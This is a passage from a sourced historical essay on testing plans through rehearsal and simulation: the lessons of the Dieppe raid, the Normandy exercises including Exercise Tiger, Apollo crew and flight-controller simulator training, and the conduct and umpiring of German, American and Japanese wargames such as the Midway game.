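| Provide overwhelming fire support, including from close inshore | New gun and rocket craft, six battleships, and more than 11,000 tons of bombs in 24 hours, against about 60 tons at Dieppe | Baillie-Grohman wanted a battleship |
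| Land tanks only after clearing the anti-tank defences | Amphibious tanks, and engineers' tanks for removing obstacles | Canadian staff officers at first doubted the wisdom of landing tanks on the seafront |
| Form permanent naval assault forces that train with the army | Force J, with standard instructions for assault landings | Mountbatten agreed to this two days before the raid |
| Go round the flanks of a strongly defended place | Landings on open beaches, with prefabricated "Mulberry" harbours to supply them | The first draft of the Dieppe plan had landings only on the flanks |

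On 7 June 1944, the day after the Normandy landings, General Harry Crerar, the senior Canadian officer responsible for the raid, argued to a group of officers that it had been valuable. *The Raid on Dieppe, 19 August 1942*, the next chapter of the same Canadian summary, prints his remarks. He said that until Dieppe, senior commanders had believed surprise could replace overwhelming fire. The raid proved them wrong and led to new methods, which a Canadian division first demonstrated in Exercise Pirate in October 1943. The Americans also heard about Dieppe directly from Captain John Hughes-Hallett, who had commanded the raid's naval force and lectured on it in May 1943 at a conference on landing assaults held by the US Army's Assault Training Center.

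Critics answer that the lessons were either well known or so obvious that the planners should have applied them in the first place. Much of the equipment would probably have been developed anyway. In *'Hell has many different names'*, Speller describes the development of equipment and techniques for major landings as a separate effort that ran alongside the raids, and considers it more important in the long run.

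The people who vouched for the raid also had reasons to defend it. Crerar had pressed for his troops to take part in raids. The Admiralty history draws heavily on the report by Combined Operations Headquarters, which had proposed the operation. *Writing the History of the Dieppe Raid* explains that the Canadian official historian was not fully independent either, because he had to depend on British historians.

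The lesson about tanks fits neither side's argument well. In its report, Combined Operations Headquarters recommended landing tanks later, once the anti-tank guns were out of action. In Normandy the Allies instead landed tanks at the very start, using new versions that could swim ashore or clear obstacles. The Allies had learned of the problem at Dieppe, but they did not adopt the report's solution.

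The critics seem right that the raid revealed little new. It probably served mainly to persuade people with authority to pay for things that specialists already wanted. The navy's leaders, for example, finally accepted the need for permanent assault forces. An exercise might not have persuaded them about fire support, because someone would have had to estimate how many defenders the guns had disabled, and a sceptic could have disputed the estimate. But it's hard to see why persuading them required two infantry brigades. Some other lessons, such as the need for reliable communications between the beach and the commander's ship, could have come from an ordinary exercise with a few radios switched off.

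A trial against a real enemy also lets the enemy learn. The Germans concluded from Dieppe that they could defeat an invasion on the beaches and that the Allies would begin by trying to seize a port. So they concentrated their defences around ports and built only a thin line along the coast of Lower Normandy, where the Allies landed. This helped the Allies, but the Allies had not planned it, and the Germans might have drawn a more accurate conclusion.

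### Building up to a full rehearsal

The Normandy exercises progressed from small tasks to complete landings. At the Assault Training Center in north Devon, small teams of American soldiers practised leaving a landing craft or attacking a concrete strongpoint with explosives. Larger units then landed together in exercises such as Duck, Fox and Beaver in the first months of 1944. After these exercises, entire assault forces loaded their ships, made a sea passage and landed, with their supplies following.

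This order made faults easier to trace. If a team cannot destroy a bunker on a quiet training ground, its officers know the problem is in the team's methods or equipment. The same failure during a landing by 30,000 men might come from a late boat, a lost radio or many other causes. But faults in timing between units appear only when everyone takes part.

The planners chose beaches that resembled those in Normandy. Slapton Sands in Devon has a gravel beach with a narrow strip of land and a lake behind it. This was much like Utah, the westernmost invasion beach, where the Germans had flooded low ground inland. The British government moved about 3,000 people out of the area in late 1943 so that the troops could use live ammunition. Historic England's *Witnessing Exercise Tiger* notes that Slapton Sands did not perfectly match either Utah or Omaha, the other American beach.

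### Exercise Tiger

Exercise Tiger, from 22 to 30 April 1944, was the full rehearsal for the Utah Beach landing. Rear Admiral Don Moon of the US Navy commanded the landing force of 221 vessels. General Dwight Eisenhower, the supreme commander, wanted the troops to experience something close to battle, so warships were to fire live shells at the beach before the men landed.

The practice landing on 27 April went wrong because of a change in timing. Some ships were late, so Moon postponed the landing from 7:30 to 8:30. Some landing craft did not get the message and went in at the original time, and men in the second wave came under fire from their own side.

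Nobody knows how many were hurt. A rumour in the fleet put the dead at 450, and later accounts have repeated it, but there is little reason to believe a number that high. Losing about half an infantry battalion from a force that invaded France less than six weeks later should have left clear traces in the units' strength returns and requests for replacements. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Exercise Tiger* describes other blunders openly but does not mention any deaths on the beach. Live shells and a mistimed landing could still easily have killed some men.

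The much better documented disaster came that night. Convoy T-4, eight large tank landing ships carrying engineers and vehicles, was crossing Lyme Bay to join the exercise. Two warships should have escorted it, but a landing craft had rammed one of them, HMS *Scimitar*. A replacement was available but stayed in port because of a misunderstanding, so the convoy sailed with one escort, HMS *Azalea*. German aircraft had photographed the shipping gathered along the coast. German torpedo boats, which the Allies called E-boats, attacked the convoy shortly after 1:30 a.m. on 28 April.

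The German torpedo boats sank two of the ships and badly damaged a third. One, LST-531, went down in less than ten minutes. Many soldiers had never learned how to abandon ship, and some fastened their lifebelts around their waists, below heavy packs that tipped them head down in the water. Others died of cold in water at 42°F (about 6°C).

The usual figure for the dead is 749, of whom 551 were from the army and 198 from the navy. Moon reported this total two days after the attack, but Supreme Headquarters announced only 639 in August. By either count, more men died in Tiger than in the actual landing at Utah. The gap of 110 is not surprising, since records aboard some of the ships may have been poor and the most relevant logbooks sank with them, but it has given some support to the stories about the beach.

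British radar had detected the E-boats before they attacked, and observers on shore warned *Azalea*. Her captain assumed that the landing ships had heard the warning too. They had not, because their sailing orders omitted an instruction to change radio frequency, which left the American ships listening on a different frequency from their British escort. The Dieppe report had already recommended that rehearsals include a test of communications between units.

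Before D-Day, the Allies standardised radio frequencies, gave the troops better lifejacket training and arranged for small craft to pick up survivors. They also planned a campaign against the E-boats, but the decisive attack, an air raid on the port of Le Havre, came on 14 June, eight days after the landings.

### Fabius, and the price of realism

Fabius, the rehearsal for the other four beaches, began on 3 May 1944 and was the largest amphibious exercise of the war. The force for Omaha landed at Slapton, and British and Canadian forces landed at three places farther east along the Channel coast. Two more exercises practised the later build-up of troops and supplies. Bad weather delayed the start by a day and cut the landings short on 4 May.

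The planners made no major changes to the invasion after Fabius. The exercise may have revealed no serious faults, but a large change would also have been hard to make with the invasion only a month away. A full rehearsal has to wait for a full plan, and by then there may be time to correct only minor mistakes.

Realism made these exercises dangerous. The vehicles aboard Convoy T-4 had full fuel tanks, as they would for Normandy, and the petrol fed an intense fire on one of the torpedoed ships. A vehicle needs very little fuel to drive off a ship and up a beach. Half-empty tanks would have made the loading slightly less realistic, but the troops would probably have learned just as much. A real sea passage was much more useful, since navigation and timing had gone badly wrong in Yukon I, but the convoy needed protection as good as it would have for the Normandy landings. The Naval History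 and Heritage Command judges that sailing with a single escort exposed the men to a danger that they would not face even on D-Day.

Secrecy made the exercise more dangerous. Gunners on the coast saw the E-boats but had orders not to fire. According to the Exercise Tiger Association's *The Battle of Exercise Tiger*, radio stations on shore picked up the convoy's distress calls but did not answer because the operators didn't know about the exercise. A commemorative association is a weaker source than a naval record, but its account is consistent with the other confusion that night.

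The rehearsal also endangered the secrecy of the invasion. Ten officers who knew where and when it would take place went missing after the attack. A captured officer might have exposed the Fortitude deception, which encouraged the Germans to expect the main landing near Calais. Searchers eventually recovered all ten bodies.

Safety precautions can also make a rehearsal less realistic. Commanders are sensible to stop an exercise when the sea gets rough, but the troops then gain no experience of rough seas. The Dieppe planners gave up a new rehearsal to preserve secrecy, whereas the planners in 1944 accepted the risk of large, visible exercises, which was probably the better choice for an operation with so many parts. Historic England records that Exercise Tiger was considered a success despite the deaths.

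### What the rehearsals missed at Omaha

The American troops who landed at Omaha on 6 June suffered heavier losses than the troops at any other beach. At least three things went differently from the plan, and rehearsal could have helped with each to a different degree.

The sea was rough, with offshore waves mostly three to four feet high and some as high as six. The infantry were counting on amphibious tanks, which floated inside a tall canvas screen and sank if water came over the top. Off the eastern half of the beach, officers launched 29 of these tanks roughly three miles from shore, and 27 sank. Off the western half, other officers judged the sea too rough and had the landing craft carry their tanks to shore.

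A rehearsal had already shown this danger. On 4 April, during an exercise in Studland Bay in Dorset, several British amphibious tanks sank when the weather worsened, and six men died. The officers at Omaha seem to have needed a firm limit on how rough the sea could be for a launch. Testing a single tank in gradually higher waves, with a rescue boat alongside, would have been a safer and more informative way to find that limit than a full rehearsal in a heavy sea, which would have been deadly.

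The air bombardment also failed. More than 300 American heavy bombers attacked the defences just before the landing, but cloud hid the beach and the crews had to aim by radar. To avoid hitting the approaching boats, they delayed releasing their bombs by up to 30 seconds. The aircraft were flying inland from the sea, so the delay moved the bombs away from the beach. At 200 miles an hour a bomber covers about 1.7 miles in half a minute:

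200 miles per hour × 30/3,600 hours ≈ 1.7 miles

Most of the bombs fell behind the defences, some as much as three miles inland. A full rehearsal could not have shown this safely, because it would have meant dropping bombs just ahead of real troops, but the planners did not need one. The calculation above shows that bombs released so late were bound to miss the beach defences, and the planners could have measured the aiming error of crews bombing through cloud over an empty practice range. The Dieppe planners, who also could not bomb a seafront accurately, did without the bombers, whereas the 1944 planners kept them but with a safety margin that cancelled most of the benefit.

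The third surprise was the strength of the German defenders at Omaha. Allied planners expected them to come mainly from the 716th Infantry Division, a weak formation meant only for static defence. But in March the Germans had moved much of the stronger 352nd Infantry Division up to the coast. Most Allied intelligence officers still placed it around Saint-Lô, some 20 miles inland.

No rehearsal could have revealed this, because planners can only rehearse against the enemy they believe is there. The same thing had happened at Dieppe, where the plan sent troops towards a German divisional headquarters that had moved away almost four months earlier. Only better reconnaissance would have corrected either mistake. The planners could, however, have run the landing exercises against a stronger defence than they expected, to see how large an error the plan could survive. On 6 June the infantry got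 off the beach with the help of destroyers that came close inshore to fire at the German positions. The plan survived the stronger division, but nobody had measured its margin for error beforehand.

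## Training people on failures before they happen: the Apollo simulators

The Normandy exercises mostly practised the plan as intended, but NASA's instructors spent much of their time simulating failures when they prepared astronauts to land on the Moon in the 1960s. They connected their simulators to the control room in Houston, so the astronauts and flight controllers had to deal with the same faults together.

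*Apollo Experience Report* (Woodling, Faber and colleagues, 1973), NASA's review of Apollo crew training, explains why the training relied so heavily on simulators. A test pilot can work up to difficult flying over a series of flights and learn much of the job in the air, but a space crew commits to the whole mission at lift-off, so it has to be proficient at every task beforehand.

### The simulators and their staff

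Three astronauts travelled to lunar orbit and back in the command module, and two of them landed in the lunar module. NASA had three simulators of the command module and two of the lunar module, divided between Houston and the launch site in Florida. Each contained a copy of the cabin, with couches, lockers and switches in the right places. Computers took the place of the working spacecraft systems, calculating how the engines or the electrical supply would respond and setting the dials to match.

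Programmers first tried to simulate the spacecraft's guidance computer by imitating its functions one by one, but the result was barely adequate, expensive and always late. They replaced it with an interpreter, a program that let an ordinary computer run the real flight software and respond as the flight computer would.

A television camera moving over a 1:2000 scale model of the landing site provided the view during a simulated landing. The ground simulators could not reproduce the last few hundred feet of the descent well enough, so astronauts practised those in the lunar landing training vehicle, a free-flying frame with a pilot's seat. Its jet engine held up five sixths of its weight, and the pilot supported the remaining sixth with rockets, as on the Moon.

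A full simulation of a lunar landing linked both spacecraft simulators to Mission Control and synchronized ten large computers. NASA spent 18 days on joint simulations with crews for Apollo 11 and 35 days for Apollo 14. The controllers also trained on many other days with a mathematical model and no crew in the simulators.

At the peak of preparation for the first landing, about 175 contractors looked after the simulators' software and another 200 operated and maintained the hardware. The instructors came from varied backgrounds. In *Reminiscences of Apollo*, Jackson (2019) recalls becoming an instructor in 1966 with degrees in mathematics and physics, at a time when engineers were needed for engineering work.

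Crews of the landing missions up to Apollo 15 spent slightly more than half their training time in simulators. Over the whole programme, astronauts logged about 84,000 hours of training, including 38,000 in simulators and the briefings for them, according to *Crew Training and Simulations*, SolarViews' copy of an appendix to a NASA history.

### One training run, from script to debriefing

A simulation supervisor ran each exercise. Miller, who held that job in the early 1960s, remembers that the first fault scripts were single sheets of paper. His section wrote the first documented set for a Mercury flight in 1962, with his colleague Dick Koos in the lead.

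The supervisor's team decided in advance what would fail and when, but did not tell the crew or the controllers. O'Neill, a former head of mission operations at Houston, writes in *Plan, Train, and Fly* that these failures tested both the written procedures and the mission rules, which are decisions the team agrees before a flight, such as which faults require it to abandon a landing. Controllers who broke a good rule needed practice, but if they followed a rule and it led to a bad result, the rule needed changing.

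By 1969 Koos was a simulation supervisor for Apollo. On the afternoon of 5 July, eleven days before Apollo 11's launch, he put the controllers through a simulated landing, with Dave Scott and Jim Irwin from the Apollo 12 backup crew in the lunar module simulator. Hersch's *Troubleshooting 101 (1201 actually, and 1202 too)* describes how the script made the guidance computer raise a 1201 alarm during the descent.

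Steve Bales, the 26-year-old guidance officer, did not recognise the number. He turned to Jack Garman, a computer specialist supporting him from a back room. According to Monash Lens' *Koos control*, they looked in the manual and found that the computer had more work than it could finish. They decided that aborting was the only safe response to an unfamiliar fault in the computer controlling the landing. They recommended an abort to the flight director, Gene Kranz, and the simulated landing ended there.

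In the debriefing Koos told them they were wrong. The alarm did not by itself endanger the mission, the computer had kept its critical data, and everything else was working. The next day he gave the team four more hours of training on program alarms alone.

Kranz told the controllers to work out a response to every alarm the computer could produce, and Garman wrote the results on a sheet by hand. An article reposted on a pilots' forum as *Apollo 11* quotes Bales and Garman on the work. Most of the roughly 40 alarms were harmless, but about 10 required judgement. For those 10, Garman wrote roughly that it was best to carry on if the alarm did not come too often and nothing else seemed wrong.

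### The alarms in the real landing

On 20 July, 316 seconds into the descent, the crew reported alarm 1202. It repeated 40 seconds later. Garman recognised it from his list as an alarm that did not require an abort. Bales told Kranz to continue, and Charlie Duke, the astronaut who spoke to the crew, passed this on. More alarms followed, including a 1201, and the controllers gave the same answer until Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed.

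In the popular version of this story, Koos's exercise saved the landing. Its core is well supported, since Bales, Garman and O'Neill all trace the decision to a simulated alarm, but they and later writers disagree about the details:

- O'Neill places the simulated alarm in training for Apollo 10, which flew in May. Hersch and Monash Lens give 5 July.
- History Answers' *By jove, we actually did it*, which draws on Garman, gives the simulated alarm as 1202, while Hersch and Monash Lens give 1201.
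- Hack the Moon's *Jack Garman* quotes Garman saying that Kranz ordered the list, but according to *Apollo 11's Momentous Landing Came Down to One Tough Call*, Bales asked for it.
- Hack the Moon also credits Garman with asking for the simulation tests himself, months before the launch. Monash Lens gives Koos the credit.

The instructors may have injected such alarms more than once, which would explain several of these differences. Hersch gives the most specific account, naming the date, the crew and the follow-up training, so the July run probably happened much as he describes.

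Monash Lens goes further and calls it almost certain that Apollo 11 would have aborted without the exercise. The best evidence is that the same people did abort when they met the alarm unprepared. But the knowledge they needed already existed. Adler (1998), who wrote software for the lunar module at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), says in *Apollo 11 Program Alarms* that his laboratory had extensively tested how the computer recovered from an overload. The exercise and the list gave that knowledge to someone who had seconds to use it. Without them, Garman might still have reached the right answer in time, but it would have been unwise to depend on that.

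The training also reached only part of the team. In its tribute to Garman, NASA notes that Armstrong and Aldrin had never seen the alarm in training. They had to rely on the judgement of controllers who had.

### A cause that the simulators did not contain

The guidance computer ran several jobs at once. Each job used one of seven small blocks of memory, and jobs that needed more space also used one of five larger blocks. Adler explains that alarm 1202 meant no small block was free for a new job, and 1201 meant no large one was. The computer then restarted itself, dropped the less important jobs, and resumed the important ones, such as steering the engine and running the crew's display, close to where they had stopped.

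Engineers had designed the landing programs to fit within the computer's available processing time, with little to spare. Don Eyles, another MIT programmer, told MIT News that he and his colleagues worried about fractions of a millisecond. The overload came from the rendezvous radar, which the crew would need to find the command module if they had to abort. The checklist called for the radar to be on during the descent, but its power supply was not synchronised with the others, as a designer of the landing guidance explains on Hack the Moon (2019). When the two alternating currents were out of phase, the electronics that measured the antenna's angle registered false movement and sent the computer a stream of meaningless pulses. Counting each pulse took processing time away from the landing programs.

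Eyles (2004), in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer*, puts the loss at about 13 percent of the computer's time, enough to cause five alarms and restarts. If the landing programs needed, say, 90 percent of that time, the remaining 87 percent was too little. Repeated jobs began to finish late, and new copies started before the old ones had released their blocks of memory, until none were free. A restart cleared the backlog, but the pulses continued, so it could build up again.

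Eyles's explanation is the best supported by evidence from the time. On 22 July 1969, two days after the landing, he submitted a software change request, listed in ibiblio's archive, to stop the radar's electronics from "stealing" the computer's memory cycles. Others explain the problem differently. Adler recalls that wrongly set radar switches made the computer schedule unnecessary jobs, and Hersch writes that engineers never built in the ability to handle both radars at once.

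The simulators most likely had not produced this fault because of how they were designed. They ran the real flight software, so they could display a real alarm and go through a real restart. But they simulated the radar and power supplies with calculations, so the fault would have appeared only if a programmer had thought to model the phase difference between two currents. This omission was a structural error, like the updraft missing from the fallout estimates before Trinity. A test that connected the real radar, power supplies and computer, with the switches set as they would be for the landing, might have exposed the fault.

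The training worked anyway because Garman's rule depended on what the computer was still doing, not on anyone knowing why the overload had happened. The landing guidance designer recalls that nobody in his group at MIT knew the cause either. Drilling the controllers on one particular cause would have been much less useful. The rule also guarded against faults that damaged something else as well, because it required that nothing else seem wrong.

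That safeguard worked only for problems people could see. Eyles describes a second, less famous fault in the same landing. The descent engine's thrust fluctuated wildly because of erroneous data and a control program that was only marginally stable. The lunar module, Eagle, still landed, but more because of the remaining margin in the system than because of anything the controllers had practised.

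### Apollo 13: testing a response during the flight

About 56 hours into the Apollo 13 flight, in April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded and the command module lost its main electrical supply. The crew had to survive in the lunar module on the way home. Some of what saved them existed before launch, but controllers had to invent other parts within days.

Before Apollo 13, Johnson, an engineer who worked on the command module's electrical systems, wondered what would happen if the lunar module's batteries ran low. He and a colleague wrote a procedure for charging them from the command module through an existing cable (Johnson, 2018, *Lessons Learned from 50+ Years in Human Spaceflight and Safety*). When the explosion left the command module without power, engineers used the procedure in reverse to charge its batteries from the lunar module. As with the Apollo 11 alarms, they had prepared for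 a different cause, but the method still applied.

Nobody had a ready procedure for switching the command module back on with so little power. During the flight Johnson marked up a drawing of its control panels, using red for the circuit breakers to close and blue for those to leave open. The flight controllers turned the drawing into a checklist to read to the crew over the radio. They also talked the crew through adapting an air-purifying canister from the command module to fit the lunar module, using tape and covers from the flight plan.

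SolarViews records that during Apollo 13, astronauts on the ground tried improvised procedures in the simulators before controllers sent them to the crew. Instructors used the simulators before flights to test whether people knew the right response, but these astronauts were testing whether a proposed response was right. An error in the simulator would lose only a little time, which allowed some of the trial and error that a space flight rules out. The simulator cabins had warm, regulated air, so a run could check the order of the switches but could reveal little about how equipment would behave after days unpowered in the cold.

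Such trials also proved useful at other points in the programme. At a meeting recorded in the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project's *Simulation and Training* (2001), the software engineer Margaret Hamilton recalled Eyles testing a fix in a simulation during a mission. His first version failed, and Houston received the fix only after he had changed it and the second version had worked. Hamilton did not name the mission, but Adler describes a similar repair by Eyles on Apollo 14, when a faulty switch threatened to abort the landing.

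Earlier in the Apollo 14 flight, the command module had repeatedly failed to latch on to the lunar module. Johnson had written an emergency procedure for the latching mechanism, and the astronaut Ken Mattingly took a crew tool kit to a command module that had already flown in space to see whether he could reach the right connector. The old spacecraft was a better model for this test than any computer, and Mattingly found that he could reach the connector. The crew docked before anyone needed the procedure, but knowing that it would work helped Mission Control decide to continue to the Moon.

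### Which kinds of fidelity were worth paying for

Woodling and colleagues conclude that some kinds of realism were essential and that NASA had overspent on others. This is an informed judgement based on their experience, as they did not compare crews who had trained on better and worse simulators.

| Kind of fidelity | NASA's conclusion | Cost or compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Controls and displays | Essential, including the force needed to move a switch | Ordinary commercial switches usually worked as well as flight hardware, at a fraction of the price |
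| View from the windows | Mandatory for any task done by eye | The optical displays made up 30 to 40 percent of a mission simulator's cost |
| Physical motion | Necessary for certain phases, such as the final approach to the surface | Separate machines with extra safety precautions |
| Agreement with the latest spacecraft and flight plan | Necessary | More than 30 changes a month before the first landing |
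| Heat, noise and tumbling | Much less important once the Mercury flights showed that crews coped well | NASA reduced this training for later programmes |

NASA had trouble keeping the simulators matched to the changing spacecraft. While training for what was to be the first crewed Apollo flight, Gus Grissom became so annoyed by the differences that he hung a lemon on the simulator. By January 1970 NASA had approved 1,050 changes to the command module simulators, about 700 of them to match changes in the spacecraft.

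NASA spent too much on the simulators' window displays. In the command module simulator, only the telescope needed a highly accurate view of the ground, for tracking landmarks, yet the designers gave four other windows equally elaborate projectors, each with more than 30 computer-controlled motors. Woodling and colleagues think much simpler equipment would have been good enough. They recommend that future designers first decide what each scene is for, then require only what fairly simple hardware can deliver.

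Some inaccuracies made the simulated task easier than the real one. In the lunar module simulator, small polished balls represented stars, and a coating on some of them produced a halo. The stars with halos all happened to be ones astronauts used for navigation, so a trainee could pick them out without knowing the constellations. The command module's simulated sextant showed the distant lunar module without the Moon's surface behind it, which made it much easier to find than in flight. Errors like these are more worrying than ones that make a task harder, because trainees can succeed in the simulator without having the skill.

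Training for weightlessness in a water tank erred on the safe side. Water resists movement, so astronauts generally found a job harder in the tank than in orbit, and SolarViews reports that they could usually do in space anything they could do in the tank. The physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere had likewise chosen assumptions that made ignition look more likely.

### How much of Apollo 11 was a first attempt

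NASA prepared for the Moon with real flights as well as simulators. The Gemini flights of the mid-1960s gave planners data on how two spacecraft meet in orbit. In 1968, the uncrewed Apollo 5 flight tested the lunar module in Earth orbit, and the computer shut down the module's descent engine after a few seconds because thrust had built up more slowly than expected. Joe Gavin, who ran the lunar module project at its manufacturer, Grumman, told the Apollo Guidance Computer History Project that once engineers understood the cause, they felt able to skip a second uncrewed flight.

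In March 1969, Apollo 9 carried out the first separation and rendezvous of the two spacecraft, in Earth orbit, according to a note to the published recollections of Scott, one of its crew. Apollo 10 then took both spacecraft to lunar orbit. By July most of the journey had already worked at least once, and the only parts no crew had attempted before Apollo 11 were the final descent, the work on the surface and the take-off from it.

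Apollo crews could also abort the landing during much of the descent. NASA would have lost a mission and some prestige, but the lunar module could have returned to the command module and another crew could have tried later. An uncrewed lander falling towards Mars has no way back to orbit. A crash or a failed take-off from the Moon would have been irreversible. Simulation therefore had to make up for less missing experience than the phrase "first Moon landing" suggests.

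Learning from earlier flights could also create new faults. According to O'Neill, trouble tracking the lunar module during Apollo 10 contributed to the decision to leave the rendezvous radar on for the next descent. If he is right, a sensible correction produced the combination of equipment that overloaded the computer, which nobody had used in a landing before Armstrong and Aldrin.

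## Running a wargame and keeping its result honest

Apollo's instructors chose each fault in advance, and the fault did not adapt to the controllers' response. An enemy commander does adapt, so military planners have people play the enemy in a wargame. An umpire then often decides what happens, and the umpire may work for the officer whose plan is being tested. The Apollo simulators hardly had this problem, because equations determined what happened when an astronaut fired a simulated engine.

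### From the question to the debriefing

Between the two world wars the German armed forces relied on wargames more than any others did, partly because the Treaty of Versailles limited them to 100,000 men and banned tanks, aircraft and submarines. Vego (2012), in *German War Gaming*, describes their procedure, which went roughly like this:

1. **Fix the question.** A director, chosen for ability rather than rank, wrote a starting situation that suited the purpose of the game.
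2. **Choose the players.** One team played Germany and another the enemy, now usually called Blue and Red. In a game about invading France, held in the last days of 1939, the head of army intelligence on western armies led Red.
3. **Give each side its information.** Commanders learned only what they would know in the field.
4. **Play the moves.** Each side made its decisions and issued orders. The director moved the clock forward in long jumps while the forces were far apart and in shorter ones as they closed.
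5. **Adjudicate.** The director or umpires decided what followed from the two sets of orders.
6. **Debrief.** A day or two after play ended, the director spent up to half a day on the decisions that had mattered, including his own.
7. **Record what the result depends on.** The director's report on one naval game of 1937–38 ran to 68 typed pages, and officers then wrote separate studies of the problems it had raised.

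The moves took up little of this time. The navy's main strategic game that winter lasted four months, with only six days of play.

*Improving Operational Wargaming* (Hanson, 2016), a study from the US Army's staff college, stresses the last step, in which controllers should write down why each side made its main decisions. Whenever they overrule a result, they should also record the original result and their reason.

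How much a director may interfere depends on what the game is for. In a teaching game, the director can arrange whatever events the players need to practise on. In a game that explores a problem, players need the freedom to do things nobody expected. The limits are strictest in a game that tests a plan, because Red must be free to defeat the plan and the umpires must not care who wins.

Confusing these purposes can mislead people long afterwards. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of the same new type sink. In one, the umpires are studying how well the ship can defend itself. In the other, the umpires sink ships only to see how the staff handles the reports. An analyst who counted both games as evidence against the ship would be including losses that the umpires invented in the second.

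The Germans usually rehearsed their war plans in "planning games", in which the director often played the enemy himself. Without an independent opponent, these games were closer to rehearsals on a map than to wargames.

### Rules, judgement and dice

Adjudication can be rigid or free. In 1824 a Prussian lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, published a rigid game in which umpires calculated losses from tables. Such games were slow, and many officers disliked them. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed abolishing the written rules and letting an experienced umpire decide, which made games quicker and more popular. If a computer calculates losses from the tables, the game is still rigid but can use much more arithmetic than people could do by hand. In other games, umpires consult a computer but make the final decision themselves.

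Rubel argues that the outcome of a rigid game is meaningful if the rules represent combat well, because nobody chose the outcome. In a free game, the umpires sometimes decide what situation the sponsor needs next, then devise a plausible battle that would produce it. Such a game can still reveal a flaw in a plan, but it cannot show who would win.

Rigid rules have their own problem with luck. In a game at the US Naval War College, a small Red force could score a hit only by rolling a one or a two on a ten-sided die. It did so five times in a row and crippled a larger fleet. The chance of that is

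(2/10)⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000

A Blue player complained that he was in "a dice game, not a capabilities game". An umpire who threw out the dice result would have made the game more instructive, but an umpire with that power can also throw out results that are merely unwelcome. Fixed tables avoid both problems by giving the same result whenever the same forces meet, but then the players never have to cope with bad luck.

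Rubel calls the knowledge that games produce "indicative", meaning that a game can show that something might happen and what might cause it, provided the game's assumptions hold. He watched a large American naval game in 2000 in which a few experts played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, they made quick, aggressive decisions, so Blue could strike first and win easily. The official verdict credited the win to Blue's fast, networked command system. Rubel thinks the unrealistic leadership invalidated any such conclusion.

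### Did the interwar games foresee the war?

Some German wargames produced impressive forecasts. In May 1939 an air force command gamed an air war against Britain and concluded that the air force could not win quickly. Its bombers lacked the range to reach Britain's western ports, and the British warning network would give defending fighters time to prepare. The Battle of Britain confirmed this the following year, although the players had wrongly assumed that most of the Royal Air Force would be in France.

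Games also gave commanders practice. General Heinz Guderian had gamed his crossing of the river Meuse before the invasion of France in 1940. When told to attack, he reissued the orders from the game with a new date and time.

A February 1941 wargame about invading the Soviet Union closely predicted how many Soviet divisions the Germans would destroy but badly underestimated how many more they would face. Vego reports that the players expected to destroy about 240 divisions and face only 60 more. The Germans quickly destroyed 248, but then faced another 220.

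| | Game | Invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet divisions destroyed | 240 | 248 |
| Divisions still to fight | 60 | 220 |
| Total | 300 | 468 |

The forecast of divisions destroyed was within about 3 percent, but the players made the structural error of underestimating how many divisions the Soviet Union could raise.

A supply game two months earlier had dealt with how to sustain three million men up to 500 miles from their bases. Around that time senior officers raised the need for winter clothing, but Hitler dismissed the concern because he expected to win before winter.

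The US Naval War College has an even better reputation for wargaming. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the Second World War, later said its students had played out the war with Japan so often that nothing surprised them except the kamikaze attacks.

His claim is hard to test, because some games in two decades of play were bound to resemble the real war. We can't tell how well the games predicted it without knowing how often they also included events that never happened. Pearl Harbor also counts against his claim, since Japan began the war by surprising the fleet there.

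One finding that does hold up is that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases on the way, in the Marshall, Caroline and Mariana Islands. The games showed this repeatedly in the 1920s and 1930s. Many officers preferred to sail straight from Hawaii, and Rubel notes that the navy took years to give up the idea. American forces did seize bases in the Marshalls and Marianas in 1944.

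Like the German forecast about bomber range, this finding depended mainly on distance and supply, which an enemy can do little to change. The evidence that the games predicted Japan's decisions is much weaker.

### The Midway games

In early May 1942 the staff of Japan's Combined Fleet wargamed its next operation, the capture of Midway Atoll, aboard the battleship *Yamato*. The fleet's commander, Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, hoped to draw out the American aircraft carriers and destroy them. His planners assumed that the carriers would stay at Pearl Harbor until the attack began and then take three days to arrive. The chief umpire was Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, Yamamoto's chief of staff.

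In the familiar story, the umpires twice overruled results that hurt Japan. Hanson describes both:

- Red's carriers arrived early, attacked the Japanese carriers from the flank and badly damaged them. An umpire declared this impossible and removed the American carriers as a threat, despite the Red player's tearful protests.
- An umpire, Masatake Okumiya, ruled that bombers based on Midway had scored nine hits and sunk the carriers *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the nine hits to three, which sank only *Kaga*. A sunken carrier then returned for the next stage of the game, an advance on New Caledonia and Fiji. Hanson names *Akagi* in one place and *Kaga* in another, but under Ugaki's ruling it must have been *Kaga*.

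On 4 June the real American carriers were waiting on the flank, and Japan lost four carriers.

Historians have several doubts about this story. The ruling on the bombers was probably sound, since aircraft bombing from level flight at high altitude rarely hit moving ships. Rubel considers the nine hits a very unlikely dice result that the umpires were right to correct. In the real battle, the high-level bombers from Midway hit none of the Japanese carriers, and dive-bombers from the American carriers did the fatal damage.

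There is also reason to doubt the witnesses. The account of the bomber ruling comes from a book by Okumiya and another Japanese officer, Mitsuo Fuchida. Hanson notes that the historians Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully accuse Fuchida of deliberately misrepresenting events, though mostly those of the battle itself. Okumiya was hardly impartial either, because it was his ruling that Ugaki changed.

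Accounts of the ambush differ too. Rubel writes that somebody asked what would happen if American carriers attacked while the Japanese were raiding Midway, and that the question seems to have gone unanswered. In Hanson's account, Yamamoto himself asked this at the end of the game. He criticised the carrier commander, Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, for having no plan for such an attack, and told him to keep half of his level bombers in reserve, armed with torpedoes. If so, the game did reveal the danger to the man in charge. But Yamamoto gave only a spoken order, which Nagumo's staff failed to follow, and nobody added search flights to the northeast.

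The same navy had recently run much better games. In September 1941, Captain Kanji Ogawa, a former naval attaché in Washington, led Red in a game of the attack on Pearl Harbor. His patrols found the attackers, and he disrupted both waves of aircraft and sank two carriers. The planners then changed the route and added a fast run south on the last night. After another game in October, Yamamoto demanded six carriers instead of four. In February 1942, a game about attacking the British in India went badly, and the navy dropped the idea.

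Hanson blames the change on overconfidence after a string of victories. Ugaki wrote in his diary after the battle that "we had all become conceited because of past successes".

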